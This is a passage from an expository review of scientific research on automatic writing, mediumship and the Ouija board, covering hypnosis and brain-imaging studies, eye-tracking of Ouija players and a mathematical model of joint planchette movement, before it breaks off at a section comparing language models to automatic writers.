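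Wegner and his colleagues also relied on research into automatic behaviour, including reports that people walk more slowly after thinking about the elderly and do better at trivia after thinking about professors. In 2012 a team in Belgium timed the walking automatically and found the slowing only when the experimenters expected it. In 2018 a joint project by 23 laboratories found that thinking about professors had no overall effect on trivia scores. The evidence that unconscious influences run most of our behaviour is therefore weaker than it looked when Wegner wrote his book. His theory of how people judge their own agency doesn't depend on that evidence, because people could infer their agency from cues whether or not their intentions cause their actions.

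If the strong claim is right and conscious thoughts never cause actions, a novelist who plans a chapter and then writes it differs from Cummins only in what each believes about the words. If they sometimes do, the novelist's plan may have shaped her chapter. She could test this by changing the plan and seeing whether the chapter changes too, without relying on how the writing felt. A medium who believes she is only listening has no plan to change, or none she knows of, but an experimenter can vary what she has recently read or heard and look for it in the script.

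## Automatic writing in the laboratory and the scanner, 2012 to 2026

Wegner's students only had to press a key for "yes" or "no", so one question about who was influencing the answers covered everything they did. Someone who writes a sentence has to think of the words and then move a hand to put them on paper, and can feel that either part is not their own doing. *Using hypnosis to understand symptoms of disorders of thought*, from King's College London, describes two Caravaggio paintings of Saint Matthew, one in which an angel guides his hand across the page and another in which the angel descends to guide his thoughts.

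Automatic writers' accounts differ in the same way. Sidney Dean recognised the hand as his own but not the dictation, and Cummins thought she was listening. Pessoa's arm seemed to rise by itself. A person who felt in control of the words but not of the hand would be much like someone dictating to a secretary, and would still feel like the author. Felt authorship therefore depends more on feeling in control of the words than of the hand.

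Both experiences occur as symptoms of schizophrenia, where psychiatrists call them thought insertion and alien control. Polito's team had imitated them with hypnotic suggestions in the Clever Hands quiz.

### The Engineer

Eamonn Walsh, Quinton Deeley and their colleagues at King's College London used hypnosis to produce the two experiences separately. In *Using suggestion to model different types of automatic writing* (Walsh, Mehta and colleagues, 2014), highly hypnotisable volunteers heard the beginning of a sentence and thought of a short ending. A volunteer who heard "She opened the window to let in" might think of "some air". They held the ending in mind until a tone sounded, then wrote it down. Because volunteers composed the ending before writing it, the researchers could ask about each step separately.

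Sometimes the hypnotist suggested that an "Engineer" was inserting the endings into the volunteers' minds, and sometimes that the Engineer was controlling their hands as they wrote. The volunteers rated how much control they had over the thinking and the writing, how much each felt like their own, and how aware they were of each. Hypnosis without either suggestion lowered all three ratings slightly. The suggestion about thoughts mainly lowered control and ownership of the thinking, and the suggestion about the hand mainly lowered them for the movement.

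Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and they usually treat it as good evidence that two abilities depend on different processes. If brain damage only ever impaired one ability, that ability might just be more fragile, but fragility can't explain why other patients lose only the other one. The inference is weaker here because the hypnotist told the volunteers which part they would lose, and a volunteer who simply reported what the hypnotist had described would have given the same ratings. Still, the volunteers could distinguish a foreign thought from a foreign movement, as Dean did, and did not just report a general feeling that somebody else was writing.

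Ganos, Ferguson and colleagues (2025), in *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience*, describe a measure that is harder to fake than a rating. In one experiment, people judged when they had pressed a key. People normally judge a voluntary press to have happened slightly earlier than a passive movement, but when a hypnotist suggested that they would move automatically, they timed their own presses much as they timed passive movements. As with intentional binding, someone who was pretending would be unlikely to know which way to shift her answers. Walsh's ratings would be easier to fake, since the desired answer was obvious.

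### A fake brain scanner

People can also disown a thought without hypnosis. The Psychologist's *Using a cocktail of magic and fMRI, psychologists implanted thoughts* (2016) describes how Jay Olson and colleagues at McGill University did this by deceiving volunteers, who went through a realistic safety check and lay in a mock scanner. In one task, the volunteers silently chose a two-digit number and the machine supposedly read it. In the other, the machine supposedly put a number into their minds.

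Each time, a researcher seemed to write the machine's number on a clipboard, asked the volunteer to name hers, and turned the clipboard round to show the same number. According to The Psychologist, he probably wrote it only after she had spoken, using a magician's false thumb-tip with a piece of pencil lead in it.

The volunteers were free to choose in both tasks, but they reported less control and took longer to choose when they thought the machine was influencing them. Olson's team repeated the experiment and interviewed people afterwards. One said that a number had "popped in", and others described "some kind of force" or a voice dragging them away from the number they already had in mind.

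This is roughly what retrospective inference predicts, because the main difference between the tasks was the story about the machine. But the delay suggests that the story also changed how people chose. People who expect a number to arrive may wait for one instead of picking it, in which case they are partly right to say they had less control. The matching clipboard also looked like proof that the machine worked, so people might reasonably have lowered their ratings however the choice had felt. The interviews are better evidence that the experience itself changed, although the researchers had excluded the few people who doubted the machine.

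Eckstein, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Induced feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations in healthy subjects*, used a similar deception with 60 people. They asked participants to imagine things while supposedly influencing them through a weak electric current, eye contact or a touch on the hand. All three methods produced feelings of outside influence. *Increased feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations*, a later study that included patients with psychosis, reports that what the researchers told people mattered more than the physical set-up. The participants could not tell better than chance when someone was really trying to influence them, but they felt more influence when they assumed that someone was.

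### The supplementary motor area

Walsh's group also scanned 18 volunteers while they completed sentences under the two suggestions, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. *The functional anatomy and connectivity of thought insertion and alien control* (2015) reports that the left supplementary motor area was less active under both suggestions. This area, near the top of the brain and just in front of the region that sends commands to the muscles, helps to prepare movements. Its activity was also coordinated differently with activity in language and movement regions. The researchers concluded that the area is central to people's sense that they control and own their thoughts and movements.

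An earlier study by the same group, *Using Hypnotic Suggestion to Model Loss of Control and Awareness of Movements* (Deeley, Walsh and colleagues, 2013), had pointed to the supplementary motor area. The researchers told hypnotised volunteers that their right hand would move a joystick "all by itself". When the volunteers felt less control, activity in this area was less closely coordinated with activity in other motor regions. The group also cited evidence that stimulating the area with electrodes gives people an urge to move. This is some causal evidence linking the area to the feeling of being about to act, but it concerns movement, not composing sentences.

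Deeley's group started with 33 unusually hypnotisable people, all of whom had scored at least 8 out of 12 on a standard scale. The group dropped seven because suggestion did not reliably change their sense of agency, and others were unavailable or unsuitable for scanning. Of the 15 people scanned, four were lost to technical problems, which left 11. Choosing people who respond to suggestion is reasonable when the aim is to study the response, but it leaves open whether the same brain changes occur in less hypnotisable people who write automatically.

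It is also unclear what the lower activity means. A volunteer who believes that the Engineer will supply the words or move her hand may prepare less. Alternatively, she may prepare as usual while the brain processes that make her aware of preparing are less active. The first possibility is closer to dissociated control theory, on which the suggestion triggers the act, and the second fits cold control theory. These scans do not show which is right, because they do not show whether the supplementary motor area carries the intention or the awareness of it.

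The two suggestions had different effects elsewhere in the brain. When the Engineer was supposedly moving the hand, parts of the cerebellum and parietal cortex were more active, while the sensorimotor areas for the hand were less active. When the Engineer was supposedly inserting thoughts, regions involved in language, movement and thinking about oneself were less active.

On the comparator account, a movement feels foreign because the brain has failed to predict its sensations. The brain normally damps down sensations it has predicted, so the regions that process them should be more active when prediction fails. *Functional neurological disorder, suggestion and virtual reality*, a 2026 review, interprets the extra activity during alien control this way. But *From Computation to the First-Person*, a 2019 review, points out that thought insertion did not produce extra cerebellar and parietal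 activity. The sign of a failed prediction therefore appeared when the pen movements felt foreign but not when the words did, which is the reverse of the pattern required for the account to explain a fluent medium such as Cummins.

Even the result for the hand has another possible explanation. Deeley's group described an older experiment in which six highly hypnotisable men raised and lowered their own arm while believing that a pulley was moving it. Their cerebellum and parietal cortex were more active than during deliberate movement, but the same was true when a pulley actually moved the arm. Deeley's group suggested that this activity might reflect how much people notice an unexpected movement, so it may not be what makes the movement feel involuntary.

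### Writing without noticing

In the next study, the Engineer also took away the volunteers' awareness of what they were writing. *Brain mechanisms for loss of awareness of thought and movement* (Walsh, Oakley and colleagues, 2017) analysed three conditions in 18 highly hypnotisable people. After a hypnotic induction, they completed ten sentences in each condition with their eyes closed. In the first, they thought of the endings and wrote them down. In the second, the Engineer composed the endings and moved the hand. In the third, the Engineer did both and also blocked their awareness. The hypnotist told them that the Engineer "does not want you to be aware of the end of the sentences".

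| What the hypnotist suggested | Words per ending | Delay before writing | Time spent writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; volunteers wrote for themselves | 2.8 | 1.5 seconds | 6.1 seconds |
| The Engineer composed the words and moved the hand | 2.9 | 1.7 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| The Engineer also blocked awareness | 2.5 | 1.8 seconds | 5.8 seconds |

In the second condition, the volunteers rated their awareness 1.4 points lower on a scale of 0 to 10 than when they wrote for themselves, although the hypnotist had not suggested that it would fall. They might have inferred that somebody who isn't doing the writing should be less aware of it. In the third condition, their awareness fell much further, as the hypnotist had suggested. Their writing was also slightly shorter, and they started significantly later than when they wrote for themselves. The small delay in the second condition could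 easily have arisen by chance.

The researchers then compared the third condition with the second, which differed only in the suggestion about awareness. When the volunteers reported less awareness, parts of the upper and inner left parietal cortex were less active during both the thinking and the writing. These regions help represent the body and its position in space. Walsh's team acknowledged that the scans can't show whether lower activity there is enough to reduce awareness. Magnetic pulses applied to the parietal lobe do make people less aware of their hand movements, which is some causal evidence, but nobody knows whether the pulses would affect awareness of thoughts.

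The volunteers also wrote about 12 per cent fewer characters in the third condition than in the second, so some of the difference in brain activity could reflect less work. This is more plausible for the writing period than for the thinking period, when they had not yet written anything. It might apply to both, though, because a shorter ending probably takes less effort to compose.

A more serious problem is that the volunteers rated their awareness only after a block of ten sentences, which took about five minutes. Afterwards they also remembered the third condition less well than the first. Their reports of unawareness might therefore reflect forgetting, as with Janet's patients. Asking them after each ending, before the next sentence began, would leave less time to forget. A recognition test like the one Diane and John took would also show whether the volunteers remembered words they claimed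 not to have noticed.

### One spontaneous writer

Walsh's volunteers wrote sentence endings of two or three words after a hypnotist had told them what to experience, whereas a medium can write for an hour without a hypnotist. Walsh's team thought that mediums might learn similar suggestions by watching other people and absorbing what their culture expects. That is plausible, but the sentence task can't test it because the volunteers had no such history.

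Cardeña, Lindström and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison so far in *A neurophenomenological fMRI study of a spontaneous automatic writer*. They scanned one person, NN, who wrote automatically without hypnosis, and four highly hypnotisable people who did so under suggestion. All five also copied complex symbols as a comparison task. All five participants reported less control and agency during automatic writing than during copying. Their supplementary motor area, left insula and premotor cortex on both sides were also less active during automatic writing, while the regions where the temporal and parietal lobes meet were more active on both sides.

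The lower activity in the supplementary motor area matches the result from King's, this time in someone whose automatic writing did not depend on a hypnotist. But copying symbols is a poor control because it requires looking closely at an unfamiliar shape and reproducing it, while automatic writing requires language and well-practised strokes. Premotor regions may be less active during writing because the movements are easier, whether or not the writer feels in control. Ordinary writing of about the same length and on the same subject would be a better comparison.

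During automatic writing, the hypnotised group had lower activity than NN across much of the brain, but higher activity in some frontal and parietal regions. The researchers concluded that spontaneous and suggested writing had similar effects on agency but only partly overlapping effects on cortical activity. Because NN was the only spontaneous writer, nobody can tell which differences come from years of practice, which come from hypnosis and which are peculiar to NN, so it would be risky to use the hypnotised writers' scans as a model of a medium's brain activity.

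### Scans of mediums in trance

The first brain scans of people writing for spirits came from Brazil, where mediums call the practice psychography. In *Neuroimaging during Trance State*, Peres, Moreira-Almeida and colleagues (2012) studied ten mediums who took no payment for their mediumship. Each wrote for 25 minutes in trance and 25 minutes in an ordinary state, in random order. In the ordinary state, they wrote their own thoughts on a similar subject.

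The researchers used SPECT scanning because it let the mediums write at a table in a quiet room. Ten minutes into each session, they injected a radioactive tracer that settled in the brain according to blood flow at that time. They could scan the mediums afterwards and still see the blood flow pattern from the writing.

Blood flow in the brain did not differ significantly between trance and ordinary writing for the ten mediums together. The researchers then compared five very experienced mediums, who wrote about 16 spirit texts a month, with five less experienced ones, who wrote about five. In six brain regions, including some involved in language and memory, the less experienced mediums had more blood flow in trance than in ordinary writing, and the experienced ones had less. The experienced mediums reported a deeper trance, with little or no awareness of what they were writing. The others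 usually said that phrases came to them as if someone were dictating.

Peres and colleagues called the study exploratory and used a lenient statistical threshold. With only five people in each group, one unusual participant could strongly affect the result, so the difference between the groups needs to be replicated.

A specialist in Brazilian language and literature, who did not know which group each writer belonged to, also marked the texts from 1 to 4 on punctuation, vocabulary and spelling, agreement, development of the subject, sentence structure, and consistency. The researchers treated the total as a measure of complexity, although several of the criteria mainly reward correct writing. The trance texts averaged 16.8 out of 24 and the ordinary texts 14.4. Eight of the 20 printed totals do not equal the sum of their six marks. Correcting them gives averages of 16.7 and 13.9, so the trance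 texts still score higher.

Peres and colleagues expected better texts to require more activity in the brain regions involved in planning. The experienced mediums' texts improved while activity in those regions fell. The researchers argued that this was inconsistent with faking or role-playing, and consistent with the mediums' claim that an outside source had planned the content.

The experienced mediums' lower brain activity during spirit writing may reflect practice, which often reduces the activity a task requires. They had been writing spirit messages for an average of 37 years and may have found it easier than writing about their own thoughts. They also had more activity than the less experienced mediums during ordinary writing, so part of the drop could have come from an unusually demanding comparison task. Peres and colleagues acknowledged that effort and efficiency might explain the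 differences. A practised writer who consciously made everything up might show the same pattern, so the result does not rule out role-playing. It is even weaker evidence for a spirit, because a brain scan cannot detect a source of the writing outside the brain.

The newest study added people who pretended to be mediums. Pinto, Toutain and colleagues (2026), in *Brain activity and the production of written text during mediumistic trance*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of nine Brazilian Spiritist mediums and nine people from similar religious communities who had no experience of trance. The groups were similar in age, sex, education and length of involvement in spiritual activities. Everyone first wrote an ordinary letter. The mediums then wrote in trance, while the others wrote as if they were a dead person of their choice. They all kept their eyes closed.

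Three Portuguese professors marked the texts without knowing who had written them or under what conditions. The mediums' trance texts scored higher than their ordinary letters, repeating the 2012 finding. The people who were pretending wrote equally well in both tasks, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. So mediums may write better in trance than in their ordinary letters, but no better than people who imitate trance writing.

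The improvement itself is uncertain. The trance texts averaged 244 words and the letters about 120, and a longer text gives a writer more room to develop and organise a subject. The statistical test also appears to have treated the three professors' marks for each text as if they came from different writers. This would count nine mediums as 27 and make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The brain recordings are also hard to interpret. During the second task, the mediums had more power than the pretenders in four frequency bands. But the gap had not changed significantly since the first task in any of those bands, and the mediums' recordings during trance writing did not differ significantly in any band from those during their ordinary writing. The researchers described the pattern as distinctive of trance, but it could partly reflect differences between the groups that existed before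 the trance began. They analysed only about the first 100 seconds of each recording, so they might have missed a trance that deepened later.

Neither Brazilian study separates the effect of practice from the effect of trance. Researchers could do so by recruiting people who often and knowingly write in an invented character's voice, such as novelists or scriptwriters. If experienced character writers also showed less brain activity than beginners and wrote better in character than as themselves, the mediums' scans would be no reason to suspect a special source of words. If they did not, trance would become a more plausible explanation, though researchers would still have to match the groups for the kind of text they were used to writing.

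## Experiments with the Ouija board, 2012 to 2026

A medium who writes alone composes the whole message, whether or not she feels that she does. At a Ouija board, two or more people move one planchette, and each may sincerely say that they did not know which letter was coming. If none of them can predict the letters, it is unclear how the planchette spells a sensible word. A player may know the word unconsciously, or the players may build it together one letter at a time, without any of them ever having the whole word in mind.

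### Answers that people thought were guesses

Gauchou, Rensink and Fels (2012), in *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions*, tested whether planchette movements can express knowledge that a player can't consciously reach. They recruited 27 university students who had never played Ouija. Each student answered 80 yes-or-no general knowledge questions on a screen, such as whether Buenos Aires is the capital of Brazil, and marked each answer as known or guessed. The researchers told them to choose "guessed" only when they had absolutely no idea.

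Next, the student sat at a Ouija board with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. After they had practiced, the experimenter blindfolded them both. The partner then took her blindfold off and never touched the planchette after that. The experimenter read each question aloud, put the student's forefingers on the planchette, and waited until it reached "yes" or "no". Students had to follow the planchette without steering it, and to nod if they ever felt responsible for its movement. They answered eight questions from the first list and eight new ones, and later answered the new ones on the screen as well.

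When students thought they knew the answer, they were about equally accurate clicking and using the planchette. When they thought they were guessing, they were right 50 per cent of the time by clicking and 65 per cent with the planchette.

These figures come from 21 students. The researchers left out two who pressed too hard for the planchette to move, two who moved it only up the middle of the board, and one who gave the same answer every time. They also left out a student who had worked out that his thoughts could influence the planchette and spent the trials concentrating on its direction.

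All the students said they had only followed the planchette. Five nodded once or twice, and explained afterwards that a muscle spasm had jolted the planchette. They were all surprised to learn they had been moving it alone. Several had suspected their partner of working for the experimenters, but only because the planchette moved so well that they thought she must be pushing it.

The students produced the answers with their own hands and memories but did not feel that they had. A partner's pushes can't explain this, because she wasn't touching the planchette. The psychologist Jay Olson, who had run the fake brain scanner experiment, told Inverse that people's sense of agency can be distorted even when only one person holds the planchette. The result counts against a comparator account in which other players' pushes create the mismatch. A defender could reply that the students were blindfolded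 and holding out their unsupported arms, so they had little feedback to compare with any prediction. Retrospective inference explains the result more easily, since the students believed that somebody else was there. To test that explanation properly, the experimenters would have needed another group who knew that they were alone.

### Whether the planchette knew more

Gauchou and colleagues also drew a bolder conclusion, that people can express knowledge through the planchette that they can't reach even by guessing. They rejected the simpler explanation that clicking and the planchette use the same knowledge but answering with the planchette takes less of it, because the two methods often disagreed. Even on questions the students thought they knew, about a quarter of their planchette answers differed from their clicked answers, and on guesses the two agreed no more often than chance. The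 researchers suggested that a separate nonconscious system, or "inner zombie", might act through movement.

The 50 per cent for clicked guesses is less informative than it looks, because the researchers chose the repeated questions so that each student had been right on half of them, including two of the four marked as guesses. Those guesses would score 50 per cent even if the student had guessed well on the full list, while the planchette's score could go up or down. The new questions did not have this problem, and since the figure for both sets together was 49.8 per cent, the clicked guesses on the new questions can't have been far from chance either. However, each student contributed only four to twelve guesses, so a few lucky answers could noticeably change the score.

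A second worry is that the experimenter, who read out the questions and then placed the students' fingers on the planchette, might have unintentionally given a slight cue if they knew the answer, as Clever Hans's trainer did. The researchers reported that the planchette's first movement always pointed toward its eventual answer, and that it never changed course unless a student was deliberately steering. A tiny nudge at the start could therefore have determined the answer.

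Moga and Dienes (2021) raised this possibility in *Expressing unconscious general knowledge using Chevreul's pendulum*, after they failed to find the effect. They followed much the same procedure with 27 Sussex students but used a pendulum, which needs no partner. The students answered 24 questions with the pendulum and on a computer, and rated their answers as certain, given with some confidence, or no better than a coin flip. Answers rated as coin flips were right 51 per cent of the time, averaged over the two methods. Together, these and the answers given with some confidence were right 53 per cent of the time with the pendulum and 54 per cent on the computer.

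The Bayes factor was 0.36 for the coin-flip answers, just short of the usual threshold for moderate evidence of no difference. It was 0.20 for the combined answers, which meets the threshold. FORRT's *Expression of nonconscious knowledge via ideomotor actions*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this replication as the only recorded attempt to repeat the study and marks it as failed.

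That label is a little harsh, because the Sussex students used a pendulum instead of a Ouija board, with no blindfold and no imaginary partner to take responsibility. They also finished in under an hour, while the original sessions took two, and waiting several minutes for the planchette might give a student time to remember something. But Moga and Dienes also doubted the original result because unconscious knowledge usually shows up in people's guesses. For example, people who have learned the pattern in strings of letters can often pick out new strings that fit it, while believing that they are guessing. If the students had known more than they realised, their clicked guesses should have done better than chance.

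The pendulum was about as accurate as the computer overall, at 63 per cent against 61. So there is decent evidence that people's ordinary knowledge can guide movements they don't feel they are controlling, but little reason to think that these movements reveal anything beyond that knowledge. A good repeat of the Ouija experiment would play recorded questions through headphones, so that the person placing the fingers did not know what the student heard.

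### Forty players and their eyes

We can't learn much about spelling from yes-or-no answers, because the player makes only one choice. In *Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions*, Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues (2018) recorded where players looked to find out whether they knew which letter was coming. According to ScienceNordic, Marc Andersen, a postdoctoral researcher at Aarhus University in Denmark, took eye trackers to a Ouija conference in Baltimore in 2015. Forty Americans took part in pairs, and 28 of them owned a Ouija board.

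Each pair used the board as they normally would for about ten minutes, asking whatever they liked. In a separate task, the researchers asked them to push the planchette deliberately to "yes" and "no" and then to spell BALTIMORE. Two people coded the recordings by hand, noting whether a player had looked at each letter before the planchette reached it. Coding one minute of video took about an hour and a half. Players were 37.9 per cent less likely to look ahead to the next letter in ordinary play than when they were spelling BALTIMORE.

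Much of what the planchette spelled made no sense. When one player asked a spirit whether it would like to spell its first name, the planchette spelled HENRY. When another asked where the spirit had passed away, it spelled STACW. The researchers classed 67 of the usable responses from ordinary play as meaningful and 76 as not. They seem to have counted each player's recording of a word separately, because there were 33 usable responses for BALTIMORE and at most 20 pairs to spell it. There were therefore probably fewer different words than these figures suggest.

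When the researchers left out meaningless responses, players still had a 21.3 per cent lower chance of looking ahead than when they spelled BALTIMORE. Meaningless responses are harder to predict, so they might otherwise have accounted for the difference.

Chance can't explain the meaningful answers. There are nearly 12 million possible strings of five letters, and even a generous list of 12,000 words and names would cover only one in a thousand. But the players could make success easier by choosing questions with many acceptable answers, such as a spirit's first name. In another task, which the researchers did not analyse, the pairs asked the board set questions, including one that called for an open-ended answer, and only four pairs got a meaningful message in reply. So the planchette doesn't reliably produce sensible words, and an explanation has to account for the failures too.

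### A word given in advance

Andersen and colleagues took the lower rate of looking ahead as support for the comparator account. On this reading, players can't predict the letters in ordinary play, so the movement doesn't match a prediction and doesn't feel like their own.

But the comparison with BALTIMORE is confounded, because the players were both moving the planchette deliberately and spelling a word they knew in advance, the name of the city they were in. Anyone who knows that the next letter is T can look at T, whether or not they feel in control. The rate may be lower in ordinary play only because the players had not agreed on a word beforehand. Leaving out the meaningless responses doesn't solve this, because the players had not been told to spell meaningful ones such as HENRY either.

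In a fairer comparison, pairs would answer a question by deliberately moving the planchette, without talking or choosing the answer beforehand. They would feel that they were pushing but would often not know what their partner wanted to spell. If they looked ahead as rarely as players in an ordinary session, the difference Andersen's team found would not be due to feeling in control.

It is also unclear whether gaze measures predictions of the hand's own movement, which are the kind the comparator account needs. A player might predict the result of a small push to the left quite accurately without knowing whether the planchette will stop at G or H. Looking ahead to G shows which letter she expects, and that expectation is closer to the prior thought in Wegner's theory.

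### Building a word from its first letters

In ordinary play, the players got better at looking ahead by about 5 per cent with each letter of a meaningful word. When they spelled BALTIMORE, they did about equally well throughout, as one would expect if they knew the word from the start. Andersen and colleagues concluded that the first letters of a message arise more or less at random. Each letter then rules out most of the possible words, so the players' expectations converge (after H, E, N and R, both are likely to expect a Y) and their small pushes begin to agree.

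This is a plausible answer to the puzzle, because no player needs to know the word when it begins. It also explains the failures, since players may expect different letters after an opening such as STAC. But the eye movements show only that players anticipated the letters, and someone watching from across the room would also look towards Y after HENR. To show that the expectation moved the planchette, the researchers would have needed to measure the force each player applied, as Kezuka did with J and her mother. Faraday's lever would have given them a rough indication.

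The results also confirm that players often anticipate the last letters of a word. According to Wegner's theory, an anticipated letter should feel more like the player's own doing. But the researchers asked players only once, after the session, whether they had pushed the planchette, so it is unknown whether they felt more responsible for the letters they anticipated than for the others.

The researchers also counted how often at least one player in a pair looked ahead. In ordinary play this was 31 per cent more likely than for a single player. Pairs predicted the letters of meaningful words about as well as individuals did when spelling BALTIMORE. Jarrett (2018), in *Clever study shows how two minds interact to create the spooky sense*, took this to mean that the players were unwittingly taking turns controlling the planchette.

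The pair's advantage doesn't require cooperation, as the researchers recognised when they called it unsurprising. Suppose each player independently looks ahead to 60 per cent of the letters. Both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of them, so at least one will look ahead to the other 84 per cent. If players took turns, one would tend to look ahead when the other didn't, and the pair would beat 84 per cent. The team has made its data public, so somebody could check whether pairs do.

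### Believers and sceptics at the same board

After the session, the players answered questions about their beliefs and what they had felt. Those who believed more strongly that the board can contact spirits were more likely to say that the planchette had moved by itself (a correlation of 0.53) and that they had made contact with a spirit or other entity (0.64). They were less likely to say that either player had pushed it. Those who attributed the board's answers to the players' subconscious minds tended to say that the planchette had not moved by itself and that the other player had deliberately pushed it (0.44). They were also more likely to admit pushing it themselves (0.34).

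Retrospective inference predicts this pattern, since players at the same board reported different experiences depending on what they believed. But the correlations can't show whether the belief or the experience came first. Most of these people had played before, and a planchette that seemed to move by itself could have made some of them believers. Playing may also affect believers in other ways. Escolà-Gascón, Dagnall and Denovan (2025), in *Increase in Reported Anxiety and Anomalous Experiences in Paranormal Believers*, found that they reported more anxiety and more strange experiences after using the board. A better test would randomly assign newcomers to be told either that the board contacts spirits or that players move it, as Wegner's team did with the films about facilitated communication.

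The sceptics also made a mistake, because they tended to attribute the movement more to their partner than to themselves. Andersen and colleagues linked this to an experiment in which two people took turns pressing on each other's hands. Each tried to match the force they had just felt, but the force quickly escalated because people feel their own push as weaker than an equal push from someone else. Two sceptics at a Ouija board could therefore each be sure that the other was doing most of the pushing.

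Laboratory recordings of brain activity give the comparator account less support than the eye-tracking results seemed to. Hughes and Gooding (2025), in *ERP correlates of agency processing in joint action*, put a wireless mouse inside a Ouija-style planchette, which a participant moved together with the experimenters' confederate. Participants reported the strongest sense of agency when they had full control, and the weakest when they held the planchette passively. If their brains were predicting the results of their movements, the earliest responses to those results should have depended on how much control they had. Hughes, in *Sense of agency in the Ouija board experience*, a summary for the project's funder, reports that they did not. Only the later P2 and P3 responses were smaller when the two people moved the planchette together. This fits the idea that the brain judges responsibility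 after the event, though failing to find an early difference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### A model of two people pushing

Andersen's team described how players might build a word together, but not how their pushes would combine. Taniguchi, Nagano and colleagues (2025) proposed a mathematical model of this combination in *CoCre-Sam*. They had in mind Kokkuri-san, a Japanese relative of the Ouija board in which players rest their fingers on a coin and credit its movements to a fox-like spirit.

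In the model, each player has a set of expectations about the next letter, given the letters so far. Player *i* expects letter *c* with probability Pᵢ(c). Each letter attracts the planchette in proportion to how strongly the player expects it. If the planchette is at position x and letter *c* is at g(c), the player's energy is

Eᵢ(x) = Σ Pᵢ(c) φ(|x − g(c)|),

where the sum runs over all the letters and φ grows with distance. Energy is therefore low near the letters the player expects. The paper prints this formula with a minus sign, which would drive the planchette away from likely letters, but its description makes clear that they should attract it.

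At every moment, each player pushes the planchette downhill on their own energy landscape, with some random jitter from the hand:

aᵢ = −η∇Eᵢ(x) + √(2Dᵢ) ξᵢ.

Here ∇Eᵢ is the slope of the landscape, η sets how strongly the player responds to it, Dᵢ is the amount of jitter and ξᵢ is random noise. The planchette's movement is the sum of all the players' pushes. Physicists use the same kind of equation, named after Paul Langevin, to describe how a particle moves when a force pulls it and its surroundings jostle it.

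Because the players all push the same planchette, their slopes add up to the slope of one combined landscape. If they go on long enough without choosing a letter, the share of time the planchette spends at each position settles down to

p(x) ∝ exp(−(E₁(x) + E₂(x)) / T), with T = (D₁ + D₂)/η.

Adding energies inside an exponential is the same as multiplying probabilities. With two equally jittery players, T is twice what it would be for one player alone, which halves the exponent and gives p(x) ∝ √(p₁(x) p₂(x)), where p₁ and p₂ describe where the planchette would go if each person moved it alone. Computer scientists call this kind of combination a product of experts.

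### An example with three letters

Suppose there are only three letters, A, B and C. Moving the planchette alone, one player would bring it to them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. For each letter, the model multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Letter | First player alone | Second player alone | Square root of the product | After rescaling |
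|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.245 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.245 | 0.31 |

B is the most likely letter, although neither player alone would have chosen it most often. Multiplying the probabilities penalises any letter that either player thinks unlikely, so the pair tends towards a compromise. Two people could therefore spell something that neither would have chosen, and both could truthfully deny that it was their idea.

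The same calculation applies only loosely to what the players expect, although Taniguchi and colleagues describe the planchette as fusing the players' internal language models. In the model, a player's expectations set the strength of the pulls, and pulls add. If 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 were the first player's expectations and not the results of moving the planchette alone, the combined pulls towards A, B and C would be 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. With the letters equally far apart, the planchette would end up at A or C more often than at B. With the letters in a row, B could still be the most common result, but partly because it is in the middle. The product rule correctly combines what the players would do alone, but the pair in this model behaves like one person with the average of their expectations.

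The same reasoning casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that larger groups might produce less coherent messages because every extra player adds jitter. Every extra player also adds a pull. If five people had identical expectations and equally shaky hands, the total pull and the total jitter would both be five times as large, and the planchette would behave just as it would for one of them. On this model, a bigger group should do worse only if its members expect different things.

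### Flower names on a simulated board

The researchers tested the model on two simulated players, not on people. Each player had a simple language model that predicted each letter from the few before it, trained on samples from a list of 104 flower names. One player's samples favoured colourful flowers and the other's favoured duller ones. For each letter, the planchette took 2,000 small steps, and the letter it was nearest to most often during the last 100 steps became the next one in the word.

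Working alone, the player who preferred more colourful words spelled "petunia" most often, and the other player spelled "quassia" most often. Together they most often spelled "quaker", followed by "jacobinia" and "petunia". "Rockrose" made up about 12 per cent of their joint output, though it was not among either player's five most common words alone. On the whole, the pair's words fell between the two players' preferences in colourfulness.

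The model needed some jitter. Without it, the planchette nearly always settled on the same word in a given run, "quince" in four runs and "quaker" in a fifth. With too much, it produced mostly single letters and nonsense. Real sessions also produce plenty of nonsense, but this similarity is only modest support for the model because the researchers could set the jitter to any level.

The simulated players' success at spelling flowers is also less impressive than it sounds, because they had learned only flower names, and after two or three letters there were usually only a few left to choose from. The researchers used perplexity, a score on which 1 would mean certainty about every letter, to measure how well different rules predicted the pair's words. The product of the two players' language models scored 1.862, and the second player's model alone scored 1.855. The two scores were statistically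 indistinguishable, so the test did not show that the product rule predicts the pair's words better than one player's model does. The researchers did not report a comparison with the average.

Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data from human sessions and call the model a testable hypothesis. They also speculate that players credit a spirit because a coherent message appears that none of them feels responsible for, much as people attribute intentions to language models. The simulations can't test this explanation because the equations don't represent what a player feels. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the students in the blindfold experiment disowned answers they had produced alone.

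Researchers could test the product rule on people by combining the two Ouija experiments. They would teach players the positions of three answers, such as "yes", "no" and "maybe", and ask questions on which people's opinions differ. Each player would first answer blindfolded, with a partner who secretly let go, to show where that player moved the planchette alone. Two of these players would then answer similar questions together. If they often agreed on "maybe" when neither had favoured it alone, that would be evidence for the model. If the planchette usually went where one of them had taken it before, a simpler explanation would be that one person was doing most of the pushing.

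## Language models compared with automatic writers, 2020 to 2026

The simulated players in CoCre-Sam were small language models that had learned only flower names. Other writers had already made the comparison in the opposite direction, likening language models to automatic writers. In 2020 the American company OpenAI gave some outsiders access to GPT-3, a much larger model that could continue almost any text in fluent English. Its sentences often made sense although nobody had composed them, and essayists looking for a precedent compared it to mediums and the Ouija board. Psychologists later compared language models to hypnotised people.

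### One token at a time

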